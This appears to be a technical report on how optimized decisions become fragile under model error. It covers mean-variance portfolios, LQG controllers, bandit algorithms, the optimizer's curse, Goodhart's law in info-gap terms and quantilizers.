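If the first fund's return is e percentage points below its estimate, the regret is e − 0.1 percentage points once e exceeds 0.1. This regret grows linearly with the error, while the producer's grows with the square of the error. The producer's best output shifts gradually as the price changes, but the investor's best choice switches all at once from one fund to the other, so an error large enough to change which fund is better leaves all the money in the worse one.

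A corner solution can also protect against error. If the second fund's estimated return were 3%, the first could fall short by up to 2 points without any regret, whereas every error causes the producer a little regret. A corner is dangerous when the gap between the options is small compared with the likely error, but hedging then costs little. With the original estimates, splitting the 100 evenly gives up only 0.05 if they are right, and halves the regret to 0.45 if the first fund returns 4%.

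Zeroing does not predict this kind of fragility, since the producer's choice and the investor's both have zero robustness at their predicted rewards. The fragility can also occur without zeroing. Suppose the first fund is a deposit with a guaranteed return of 5%, and only the second fund's return is uncertain. Putting everything in the deposit earns the predicted 5 whatever the second fund returns, so this choice has unlimited robustness at that reward. But if the second fund returns 6%, the investor has a regret of 1.

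### Mean-variance portfolios

Most investors also care about risk. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed choosing the mix of assets with the best balance between expected return and its variance. The variance term usually makes the problem smooth, so the regret is quadratic again, but the peak can be very flat when assets are close substitutes.

Take two assets whose yearly returns each have a standard deviation of 20%, and an investor who values a portfolio at its expected return minus 1.25 times its variance. The best share to put in the first asset is

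w = 1/2 + g / (0.2(1 − ρ))

where g is the estimated difference between the two expected returns and ρ is the correlation between the assets. Suppose the expected returns are in fact equal, so the best split is half and half, but the investor estimates that the first is one point higher (g = 0.01). If the assets are uncorrelated, the investor puts 55% in the first, which costs the equivalent of 0.025 points of return a year. If the correlation is 0.95, the formula gives 150%, so the investor has to sell the second asset short to buy more of the first. The same error now costs 0.5 points a year, twenty times as much.

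Richard Michaud named this problem "error maximization" in 1989. *An updated review of (sub-)optimal diversification models* (2018) explains that the optimizer gives too much weight to assets with very high estimated returns and low estimated variances, which may be the ones with the largest estimation errors. With more assets, the optimizer has more chances to favor one because of an estimation error.

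One-point errors are hard to avoid, because with an annual standard deviation of 20%, the average return over 60 years has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

The best-known test is DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). It compared 14 versions of the mean-variance model, many of them designed to reduce estimation error, with the rule of putting 1/N of the money in each of N assets. Across seven datasets, each portfolio was judged on returns that had not been used to choose it. None of the 14 was consistently better than 1/N on return per unit of risk, on the safe return an investor would accept instead, or on the amount of trading. Using figures for US stocks, they estimated that the mean-variance strategy would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why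 Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, say that this raises a serious question about the value of investment theory.

In the test, optimizing on estimates did not reliably beat equal weighting, which uses no estimates. The test doesn't show how far either was from the best possible portfolio. Equal weighting may also be a strong competitor because, when most assets move with the market, spreading money evenly comes close to holding the market.

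Later studies partly disagree about whether better methods fix the problem. *Can Volatility Solve the Naive Portfolio Puzzle?* (2020) found that strategies using only estimates of volatility generally beat or matched 1/N on six datasets. That fits the mechanism, since these strategies ignore expected returns, the hardest inputs to estimate. But Li used 6,000 sampled sets of US stocks to test 13 rules that earlier researchers had reported as beating 1/N, and the rules did significantly better than 1/N in no more than 10% of the sets. Li attributes the earlier successes to the choice of datasets. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the 2009 comparison and found that 1/N is still hard to beat.

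### Optimal controllers

In these portfolios a small error costs a limited amount. In control engineering, it can turn a finite cost into an infinite one.

A controller, such as an autopilot, reads sensors and sends commands to a system. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is optimal when the system responds linearly, the disturbances and sensor noise are Gaussian (they follow a bell curve), and the aim is to minimize the long-run average of squared deviations plus squared control effort. Its Kalman filter estimates the system's current state from the sensor readings and a model of the system. A feedback rule then multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers, called gains, to produce the command.

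Engineers judge such a design partly by its stability margins. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the system's response to commands can differ from the model before the loop becomes unstable, meaning that deviations grow without limit. The phase margin is the equivalent for delays in the loop. When the controller observes the whole state exactly, and so needs no filter, the optimal feedback rule is guaranteed to stay stable if the response differs from the model by any factor of less than two.

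John Doyle's 1978 paper *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* showed that the full LQG controller has no guaranteed stability margins.

His example is a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, which drift away from zero if nobody controls them:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

Here u is the command and w is a random disturbance of strength σ. The sensor measures only x₁, with noise. The factor m is how strongly the system responds to commands, and the model takes it to be 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a higher q penalizes deviations more heavily. The optimal feedback gain is f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the optimal filter gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Doyle showed that the loop can be stable only if

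1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

If q and σ are both 60, both gains are 10. The loop then becomes unstable if the system responds 1% more strongly than the model predicts, or 8% more weakly. As q and σ increase, both limits on m approach 1, so for any error in m, however small, there is an optimal controller that cannot tolerate it.

The regret here is infinite, because a controller designed for the true value of m would have kept the cost finite. The problem comes from the Kalman filter, which predicts the effect of each command using m = 1. If m is actually 1.01, the filter's estimate of the state is wrong by an amount that depends on the command. The next command responds to this error and changes the state again. High gains amplify the error on each pass around the loop, and the system does not settle down by itself. Doyle points out that engineers had often raised q and σ believing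 this made a design less sensitive, but in his example it makes the design more sensitive.

Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version of the example in which the controller acts ten times a second. With their values, the optimal controller becomes unstable if the system responds just 0.07% more strongly than expected. They then used reinforcement learning to find a controller, adjusting it step by step to increase its reward instead of deriving it from the system's equations. The best one performed about 8% worse than the optimal one and could tolerate a response 1.1% stronger than expected. That margin is about 15 times the optimal controller's, but still very small. Training on a simulator doesn't remove the fragility, because the search moves toward the simulator's optimum. To reduce it, they propose disturbing the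 commands at random during training. Larger disturbances give wider margins but worse performance.

Not every LQG controller is fragile. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that an LQG controller designed on a slightly wrong model keeps the true system stable if the error is below a system-specific limit. The paper notes that this is compatible with Doyle's result, which rules out a limit that works for every system. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) includes a similar lemma, that if a system's parameters change by less than some system-specific amount, the behaviour of the loop under the optimal controller changes by no more than a chosen tolerance. Within such limits the cost varies smoothly, so a small enough error causes regret that grows only with the square of the error. Doyle advised checking the margins of each design.

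### Bandit algorithms

The multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is the standard model for studying whether an agent that learns as it goes can correct its own errors. In each of T rounds, an algorithm plays one of several arms and receives a random reward from that arm's unknown distribution. It has to try the arms to find out which is best, but it earns less on average whenever it plays a worse arm. Its regret is the number of times it plays each worse arm multiplied by the gap between that arm's average reward and the best arm's, summed over the worse arms.

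Many bandit algorithms play the arm with the highest plausible average, given the data so far. Arms with few plays have wide ranges of plausible averages, so the algorithms tend to explore them. The width of the ranges depends on the assumed distribution of rewards. If that assumption is right, the best of these algorithms have an expected regret that grows only with log T, at the lowest possible rate. For two arms with Gaussian rewards of variance 1 and averages 0.1 apart, this regret is about 20 log T, or 276 after a million rounds. Playing the worse arm every time would give an expected regret of 100,000.

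Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that the regret of algorithms this efficient has a very heavy tail. For Gaussian and many other continuous rewards, the probability that the regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, up to values of x proportional to T. The average squared regret therefore grows roughly in proportion to T, although the average regret grows only with log T.

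The large losses occur when the best arm's first few rewards are unusually low. The algorithm then rarely plays that arm, so it gathers little evidence to correct its estimate. Overestimating a worse arm does much less harm, because the algorithm plays that arm often and soon learns its true average.

Let the best arm have average μ₁ and the other μ₂. Suppose the algorithm assumes a variance of σ², but the true variance is σ₀². If the best arm's average reward after n plays is z, the algorithm neglects it for most of the T rounds when

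n(μ₂ − z)² / (2σ²) ≥ log T

The probability of an average as low as z is roughly exp(−n(μ₁ − z)²/(2σ₀²)). For very low z, the two squared distances are almost equal, so the probability of neglecting the best arm is about T^(−σ²/σ₀²). Neglecting it adds regret proportional to T. If the assumed variance is right, the probability is about 1/T, so neglect adds only a constant to the expected regret. If the true variance is any higher, the expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1 − σ²/σ₀²), a power of T instead of a logarithm. If it is much higher, the exponent approaches 1, and the regret grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds.

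For the two arms 0.1 apart, a true variance of 2 makes the probability of neglect roughly one in a thousand over a million rounds. Up to constant factors, this adds about 100 to the expected regret over a million rounds and about 1,000 over a hundred million. A true variance of 1.1 adds less than 1 even over a hundred million. Fan and Glynn are right that the slightest underestimate of the variance breaks the logarithmic guarantee, but a slight one can take a very long time to matter. For some rewards, a small misspecification doesn't break the guarantee. If each reward is 0 or 1 and the arms win 50% and 40% of the time, the tail falls off as x^(−1.36), which leaves room for error.

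The assumption that successive rewards from an arm are independent can also fail. If they are positively correlated, a run of bad luck lasts longer. With a correlation of 0.15 between one reward and the next, the expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^0.26, even if the algorithm has the right variance.

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to multiply the amount of exploration by 1 + b. For Gaussian rewards, this is the same as assuming a variance 1 + b times as large, so here too the cautious choice is the optimal choice on a more pessimistic model. The expected regret stays logarithmic as long as the true variance is no more than 1 + b times the original assumption, but it is 1 + b times as large when that assumption was right. They also prove that no algorithm can get a tail this light in every environment with lower expected regret. In the example, tolerating a variance of 2 raises the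 expected regret over a million rounds from 276 to about 553. On average, that increase is not worthwhile if the alternative is to risk an extra 100, but it looks better over a hundred million rounds or for someone who must avoid a very large loss.

*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) extends the analysis of the regret tail to much broader classes of rewards, though its upper and lower bounds do not always match for the most general class. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) studies errors in the form of the model. It analyzes Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random according to the agent's current beliefs and plays the best arm under that model. When there are two arms and none of the agent's models is correct, average regret disappears if learning pushes the agent's beliefs towards the better arm. Otherwise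 it can persist however long the agent plays. In one case, the agent can settle on either of two beliefs, depending on chance.

Linear bandit algorithms, which predict each arm's reward from a weighted sum of its features, can also lose a constant amount per round if the true rewards do not fit that form. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) shows that suitable versions of these algorithms regain logarithmic regret if the model's error for each arm is small in proportion to that arm's gap from the best one. This condition allows only a tiny error for arms that are nearly as good as the best.

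## The optimizer's curse compared with zeroing

Someone who optimizes a portfolio on estimated returns tends to buy the assets whose returns they have overestimated. The same happens to anyone who ranks options by noisy estimates and picks the top one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They define an option's true value as the figure analysts would reach with unlimited time and money, whereas the estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study. Even if each estimate is unbiased, so that its errors average zero, an option chosen for having the highest estimate will on average be worth less than that estimate.

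Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write v for a true value and ṽ for an estimate. Let w be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is in fact best. Then

ṽ_w − v_w ≥ ṽ_w − v_b ≥ ṽ_b − v_b

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than w. The last term averages zero because b does not depend on the estimates and its own estimate is unbiased. The shortfall of the chosen option, ṽ_w − v_w, therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever another option has some chance of getting a higher estimate than b.

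*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for decisions based on sample data and relates it to overfitting, where a model performs better on the data it was fitted to than on new data.

### How large the shortfall is

If three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This average overestimate grows slowly as options are added, from 0.56 for two to 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and about 2.5 for a hundred. It doubles if the errors are twice as large.

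The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values differ. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, and the average shortfall is 0.54. Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22, the figure Ben-Haim's notes reproduce, but corrected it after finding an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler 2007).

The wrong figure seems to be the average gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best option, rather than that of the chosen option. If so, the difference between the two figures, 0.32, is the average regret. When all three options are equal, the average shortfall is largest, at 0.85, but there is no regret because no choice could have been better.

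The optimizer's curse also depends on whether the options share errors. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is too high by half the error size on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the curse disappears.

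The producer is close to this second case, because a single price estimate determines the predicted profit of every output. Suppose the true price is 10 every season, and the producer's estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. If they choose the output that maximizes profit at the estimated price, their predicted profit averages 50.5 and their earned profit averages 49.5. The average shortfall is only 1, even though they have infinitely many outputs to choose from. The average regret is 0.5.

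### The regressional form of Goodhart's law

Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail when someone optimizes it. In the regressional form, selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the proxy as the goal plus normally distributed noise. If the goal is an option's true value and the proxy is its estimate, this is the situation Smith and Winkler describe, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional Goodhart and the optimizer's curse as the same thing.

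Garrabrant uses height as an example of a proxy for basketball ability. Taller people tend to be better players, but a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse than the best player, who he says is 6′3″.

The optimizer's curse is a Goodhart effect if that term covers any divergence between a proxy and its goal that comes from optimizing the proxy, since harder selection widens the gap between the estimate and the truth. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the curse isn't Goodhart's law, which usually says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The objection is right that the link between proxy and goal survives. Height is still as good a measure as before, because seven-footers are still better on average than shorter people.

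Either way, it gives little reason to optimize less. Garrabrant calls the regressional form by far the most benign of the four, and advises people who face only this form to choose the option with the largest proxy value but not to expect to get that value.

### Where the two results come apart

The zeroing theorem implies that any error, however small, may make an option earn less than its predicted reward. The optimizer's curse is that the option with the highest estimate earns less than its estimate on average. The theorem requires no probabilities and applies even to options that nobody has selected, whereas the curse requires a distribution of errors and a choice among several options.

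The optimizer's curse and zeroing can each occur without the other. If the producer makes 10 units every season, their robustness at the predicted profit is still zero, but their average shortfall is also zero because the estimate doesn't affect the choice. Now suppose every estimate in Smith and Winkler's two-option example is off by exactly 1. No error smaller than 1 is possible, so an info-gap model that contains only the possible values gives each option a robustness of 1 at its own estimate. The option with the higher estimate still falls short of that estimate by 0.5 on average.

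Robustness also doesn't depend on how many options someone compared. Suppose all the options have the same true value, their estimates have independent standard normal errors, and the decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate and requires a value of at least that estimate minus 1. If true values may differ from the estimates by up to h, the robustness is 1 however many options there are. But the chance that the chosen option meets the requirement is 84% with one option, 60% with three and 18% with ten.

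Ben-Haim's notes are unusual in discussing the optimizer's curse and robustness together. He lets each true value differ from its estimate by up to h times a scale s, which reflects how noisy the estimate is. The robustness of choosing an option is again its margin divided by its sensitivity, which here is s. He calls the margin a regret, but the decision maker sets it in advance by choosing r_c, whereas the curse concerns the shortfall that follows. A sensible margin would be at least as large as the expected shortfall, which can't be calculated from the robustness formula. For ten equally good options with normal errors of standard deviation s, the expected shortfall is 1.54 times s.

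The notes also use a proxy theorem to argue that the most robust option is the one most likely to meet the requirement. The simplest version assumes that the true values are normally distributed around their estimates, with standard deviations proportional to s. The curse is a reason to doubt that assumption, because the true value of an option chosen for its high estimate usually lies below that estimate, unless the true values are so widely spread that noise hardly affects the ranking. Ben-Haim could repair the argument by centring the sets on corrected estimates, but he would then need a way to correct them.

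### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's method is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior for the true values, combines it with the estimates by Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by the resulting averages. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and an estimate has normal noise with standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

m + (ṽ − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This shrinks the estimate towards the prior mean, and shrinks it more when the estimate is noisier.

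If the prior is right, correcting the estimates removes the average disappointment. Each corrected estimate is by definition the option's average true value, given all the estimates. Because the choice depends only on the estimates, this also holds for the chosen option, however many options there are.

With this normal model, options that are equally noisy keep their order, because each moves the same fraction of the way towards the same mean. The correction then changes only what the analyst expects. If the noise differs, the order can change too. Suppose the prior mean is 0 and τ is 6. A noisy option has an estimate of 10 with σ = 6, and a precise option has an estimate of 8 with σ = 1. The noisy option's corrected estimate is 5 and the precise option's is about 7.8, so the analyst should choose the precise one. (Robust satisficing also favors the precise option in this case, without a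 prior, at any requirement below 7.6.)

Equal noise may not preserve the order of the options if the noise isn't normal. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, the goal is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is the goal plus 10 or minus 10, with equal probability. A proxy value of 9 almost certainly means a goal of −1, while a proxy value of −9 almost certainly means a goal of 1. A Bayesian choosing between these two options picks the one with the lower proxy value, and can remove nearly all the noise.

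Ben-Haim objects to the distributions that the Bayesian method requires, asking "where do you get these pdf's?" The zeroing theorem makes the objection more precise. If the prior mean is m instead of 0, the precise option's corrected estimate is about 7.78 + m/37. Any m below zero brings it below 7.78, so a promise of 7.78 has zero robustness to error in the prior mean, even though the estimate has been corrected.

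The correction is still useful, because this sensitivity is low. Someone who promises 7.5 for the precise option can tolerate a prior mean that is too high by about 10. For the noisy option, the corrected estimate is 5 + m/2, and someone who promises 4.5 can tolerate an error of only 1. The ranking is also fairly robust, since the precise option stays ahead unless the prior mean is above about 5.9 or the prior standard deviation is above about 11.8.

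The average disappointment can also return if the prior is wrong. Suppose ten options have the same true value and standard normal errors, but the analyst believes that the true values vary with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst then shrinks every estimate by half, which cuts the average disappointment from 1.54 to 0.77, but it still grows with the number of options.

Garrabrant suggests a remedy that needs no prior. If a second proxy's errors are independent of the first's, the analyst can choose an option with the first and predict its value with the second, as machine-learning researchers do when they set aside test data. If the second estimate is unbiased, it has no selection bias. The bias returns, though, if the analyst rejects winners whose second estimate is disappointing and keeps looking until one passes.

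### Whether it is a solved problem

Some contributors to AI alignment forums argue that statisticians solved regressional Goodhart decades ago. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* presents Smith and Winkler's procedure as a fairly straightforward solution. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* similarly suggests that people should be able to avoid regressional mistakes, although the effect always occurs in unconstrained optimization of a fixed proxy.

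Another proposal is to penalize uncertainty, for instance by subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate when there are about 40 options. This is reasonable if the options are about equally good, because the highest of 40 estimates is then about 2.2 standard deviations too high on average. If one option is far better than the rest, it is chosen whatever the noise, and the rule makes its predicted value too low. In info-gap terms, the rule is maximin at a horizon of 2, with each option's standard deviation as its scale. It gives the precise option a score of 6 and the noisy one −2, so it ranks the precise option higher.

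*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the Bayesian guarantee fails if the prior differs from the real distribution of values. One remedy is a hierarchical prior, which the analyst partly learns from the estimates themselves. If ten estimates vary no more than their noise would predict, the true values are probably close together, and the method shrinks the estimates heavily. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, as did a separate paper a year later. A hierarchical prior works best with many comparable options, because three estimates reveal little about how widely true values vary.

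Online experiments are a favorable case because companies run so many of them. Even so, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when the same experiment both selects a treatment and measures its effect. They propose a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, which makes the results depend less on the prior. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker wants an accurate estimate of the winner or a choice with little regret.

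Rare, very large errors cause more trouble. Suppose true values are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise usually has the same standard deviation, but one estimate in a hundred has noise with a standard deviation of 100. An estimate of 3 then implies a true value of about 1.5. An estimate of 10 almost certainly has the larger noise, and implies a true value close to zero. An analyst who doesn't know about the larger noise would shrink 10 to 5 and choose that option. Garrabrant's advice to take the largest proxy value fails here too, even though every option has the same distribution of errors.

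The effect is stronger when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than under a normal distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* shows that if the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting ever harder for the proxy eventually gains nothing in the goal, whereas if the error's tail is light enough, harder selection keeps improving the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest proxy values.

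A Bayesian can correctly reply that this is a failure of the normal model, and that someone who knew the true tails would shrink extreme estimates almost to the prior mean. But rare errors are the hardest to learn about from data.

*Embedded Agency* makes two further objections to the advice to "just use Bayes!" In practice, people often can't compute the correct estimate, for example of how well a machine-learning system will do on new cases. The estimate is also trustworthy only if the prior gives some weight to the truth, and the prior of Lanzani's coin-betting agent gave it none. These objections matter little for a company with thousands of past experiments, but they do matter for a planner choosing among a few unprecedented projects, who has little evidence about how far the true values vary or how large the errors can get.

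## Goodhart effects expressed as info-gap robustness

The optimizer's curse leaves the link between an estimate and the truth as strong as it was before anyone chose an option. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is about links that break. In the early 1970s, central banks began setting targets for the money supply. Each tended to pick the measure of money that had had the steadiest relationship with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a post on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures the banks had chosen.

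Goodhart told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that a regularity found in statistics tends "to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" and based it on only a few observations. He later explained that people change their behaviour to meet a target, and that the authorities may overlook the manipulation because they want to claim success. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, about a measure that becomes a target, in 1997.

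### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term more broadly than Goodhart did, and acknowledge that their four categories do not match his original remark. The regressional form is the optimizer's curse, while the extremal, causal and adversarial forms involve more than noise.

In the extremal form, a very high proxy value takes the optimizer into a region where the proxy's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Height goes with basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes the relationship changes, as the one between altitude and wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and sometimes the proxy was only an approximation to begin with. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a machine-learning model that fits a simple curve because the more complicated terms are small in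 the data. Selection then moves towards cases where those terms are large.

In the causal form, acting on a proxy breaks its connection to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the grades but not the students' knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of question answering, where longer answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be long. If so, selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better.

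The adversarial form needs another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly apocryphal story of British officials in India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Young (2025), in *Goodhart's law or duck shoving*, describes a surgical department that has to treat patients within six months. As the deadline nears, it sends patients back to the specialist for reassessment, which resets the clock. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* calls this category too broad to be very useful. The category does overlap with the others, since an opponent can cause trouble by any of the other three routes.

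### The proxy as a nominal estimate

Manheim and Garrabrant do not mention info-gap theory. The connection between Goodhart effects and info-gap robustness is this report's analysis, not a result from either literature.

Let P(q) be the proxy's value for option q, and let v(q) be the option's true value, which nobody knows. The proxy then plays the part of the nominal estimate, and the info-gap model is

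U(h, P) = {v : |v(q) − P(q)| ≤ h · w(q) for every q}

The positive number w(q) states how large the proxy's error could be at q compared with its error at other options. At horizon h, option q is worth at least P(q) − h · w(q), so its robustness is

ĥ(q, r_c) = (P(q) − r_c) / w(q)

or zero if that is negative. Here w(q) is the sensitivity.

Both theorems hold for every option here, whether modest or extreme, so we need w to tell which options a Goodhart effect would spoil.

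If w is the same everywhere, every option has the same sensitivity, so the option with the highest proxy value has the largest margin and is the most robust at every requirement below that value. Someone who believes the proxy could be equally wrong about everything therefore has no info-gap reason to optimize less. They should only promise a lower result, like the producer who makes 10 units and tells the bank to expect 30.

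### Errors that grow away from familiar options

Now suppose that the proxy is reliable for familiar options and less reliable further out. Let q measure how far an option is from ordinary practice, with P(q) = q and w(q) = 1 + q². The robustness is then (q − r_c)/(1 + q²). Setting its derivative to zero gives q² − 2r_c q − 1 = 0, so the most robust option is

q = r_c + √(r_c² + 1)

and its robustness is 1/(2q). A proxy-maximizer would keep raising q without limit. Its robustness at any fixed requirement would be about 1/q for large q, and so would fall towards zero.

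Suppose the true value is q − q²/20 and the proxy leaves out the squared term, as in the machine-learning example. Between q = 0 and q = 1 the proxy is wrong by at most 0.05, so anyone who tested it only in that range would find it excellent. The true value peaks at 5 when q = 10 and is negative when q exceeds 20.

| Requirement | Most robust q | Its robustness | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
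| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.8 |
| 1.33 | 3 | 0.17 | 2.55 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 0.06 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 24.0 | 0.02 | −4.9 |

A robust satisficer with a modest requirement of 0.75 avoids the collapse, but gets 1.8 when they could have had 5. With a requirement of 12, they go past the peak and do worse than if they had chosen nothing, since for large requirements the most robust q is about twice the requirement. Robust satisficing therefore restrains optimization only as much as the requirement does. The trade-off theorem gives some warning, because a robustness of 0.02 is very low, but this helps only if the decision maker looks at the figure and gives up the requirement.

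Maximizing with a penalty gives the same choices. The option q = 2, which is most robust at a requirement of 0.75, also maximizes q − 0.25(1 + q²). The requirement determines the size of the penalty.

How fast w grows also matters. If w(q) = 1 + q, the robustness at a requirement of zero or more keeps rising with q and approaches 1, so the most extreme option is still the most robust. If w grows more slowly than that, robustness eventually rises without limit. For a proxy that rises in proportion to q, an info-gap analysis gives a reason to stop short of the extreme only if the possible error grows faster than the proxy.

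*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* makes a similar distinction, calling Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. It proves that the tail of the error's distribution determines which case occurs. With w(q) = 1 + q and a horizon of 1, the guaranteed value is −1 for every q, so further optimization does not improve the guarantee. With w(q) = 1 + q², the guarantee eventually falls as q increases, at any horizon above zero. The resemblance is loose, because info-gap sets have no distributions and hence no tails.

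The protection comes from the assumed shape of w, which is hard to infer from familiar cases. Between 0 and 1, the functions 1 + q and 1 + q² never differ by more than a quarter. But at a requirement of 0.75, the most robust choice is to stop at 2 if w is 1 + q², and never to stop if w is 1 + q. The decision maker must already believe that the proxy fails badly at the extremes, and the info-gap calculation turns that belief into a stopping point.

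### When the error responds to the action

Causal Goodhart is harder to express this way, because the size of the error depends on what the agent does. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds many in one place, the mills slow the wind.

Suppose the planner needs 20 units of power and estimates that each mill produces one unit. They allow each mill's output to fall short by up to a fraction h, however many mills they build. Then n mills guarantee n(1 − h) units, and their robustness is 1 − 20/n. Robustness rises with n, from 0.5 for 40 mills to 0.75 for 80, so building more always looks safer (ignoring the cost of the mills).

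Suppose each mill actually takes 1% off the output of every mill. Then 40 mills produce 0.6 units each, or 24 in total, which is enough. But 80 mills produce only 0.2 units each, or 16 in total. The robustness figures are still correct, since 80 mills would meet the requirement with any shortfall up to 75%, but building 80 mills makes the shortfall 80%. The horizon needed to include the true outcome is 0.4 for 40 mills and 0.8 for 80 mills, so comparing the two robustness values misleads the planner.

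The planner can fix this by including the response in the model. Let h be the fraction that each mill takes off the output of every mill. Then n mills produce at least n(1 − hn), and their robustness is (n − 20)/n². Robustness is highest at 40 mills, where the plan can withstand a loss of 1.25% per mill, compared with 0.94% at 80 mills. In effect, the planner has replaced w(n) = n with w(n) = n², which alone reverses the ranking.

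Info-gap theory can represent causal Goodhart once someone has thought of the mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the causal form doesn't require uncertainty, because the regulator's action changes the relationship even if the regulator understands it perfectly. A planner who understood the effect of the mills could calculate the best number. Someone who hadn't thought of the mechanism would probably write down the fixed-fraction model, and a larger h would not help them choose between 40 mills and 80.

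### Opponents

The adversarial form looks like a better fit, because robustness is already calculated from the worst u in each set, as if an opponent had chosen it. If the set at some horizon covers everything a real opponent could do, the guarantee at that horizon holds whatever the opponent's goals or skill. Past frequencies give no such guarantee, since an opponent can change what they do once they know how the decision maker chooses.

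It is hard to know how much an opponent could do. In Young's surgical department, recorded waits were presumably close to actual waits until someone set a target for them, so a planner who estimated the possible error from those older records would make w small. After the target was set, a patient with a recorded wait of under six months could have already waited a year. The target created the reason to distort the figures, so the size of the distortion can't be estimated from earlier data.

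In a simple model by Manheim and Garrabrant, an opponent benefits from the regulator's selection without influencing the regulator's measure. The opponent first selects states of the world with a high G_A · X, where G_A is the opponent's goal and X is the error in the regulator's measure. The regulator then selects states where its measure, G_R + X, is high, with G_R being its own goal. If X averages zero, the opponent's measure is uncorrelated with its goal over all states, so the opponent seems to be selecting at random. But the regulator favours states with a high X. Among those states X is positive on average, so G_A tends to be high when G_A · X is high, and the regulator ends up selecting states that suit the opponent.

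In info-gap terms, the opponent has placed the error where the regulator's procedure will select it. An opponent who knows that the decision maker trusts familiar options could also make a harmful option look familiar, so that it gets a small w. A fixed uncertainty set does not account for this unless the decision maker models how the opponent would respond to the set.

### Quantilizers

One way to limit Goodhart effects without describing the error in detail is to stay close to behaviour that people already trust. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method for this, called quantilization, for AI systems whose utility function leaves out things their operators care about. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the agent starts with a distribution over actions, for instance weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It then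 ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top n%.

Let D(q) be the probability of option q under the trusted distribution, and let f be the fraction that the agent samples from, so that f = 0.1 for the top 10%. The agent picks each option in the top fraction with probability D(q)/f and never picks anything below it. (The option on the boundary may get slightly less.) No option therefore becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was under D. If c(q) ≥ 0 is a hidden cost that the proxy omits, then

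average cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/f) × average cost under D

because each term in the average grows by at most a factor of 1/f. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much on average as the trusted distribution, and one that uses the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

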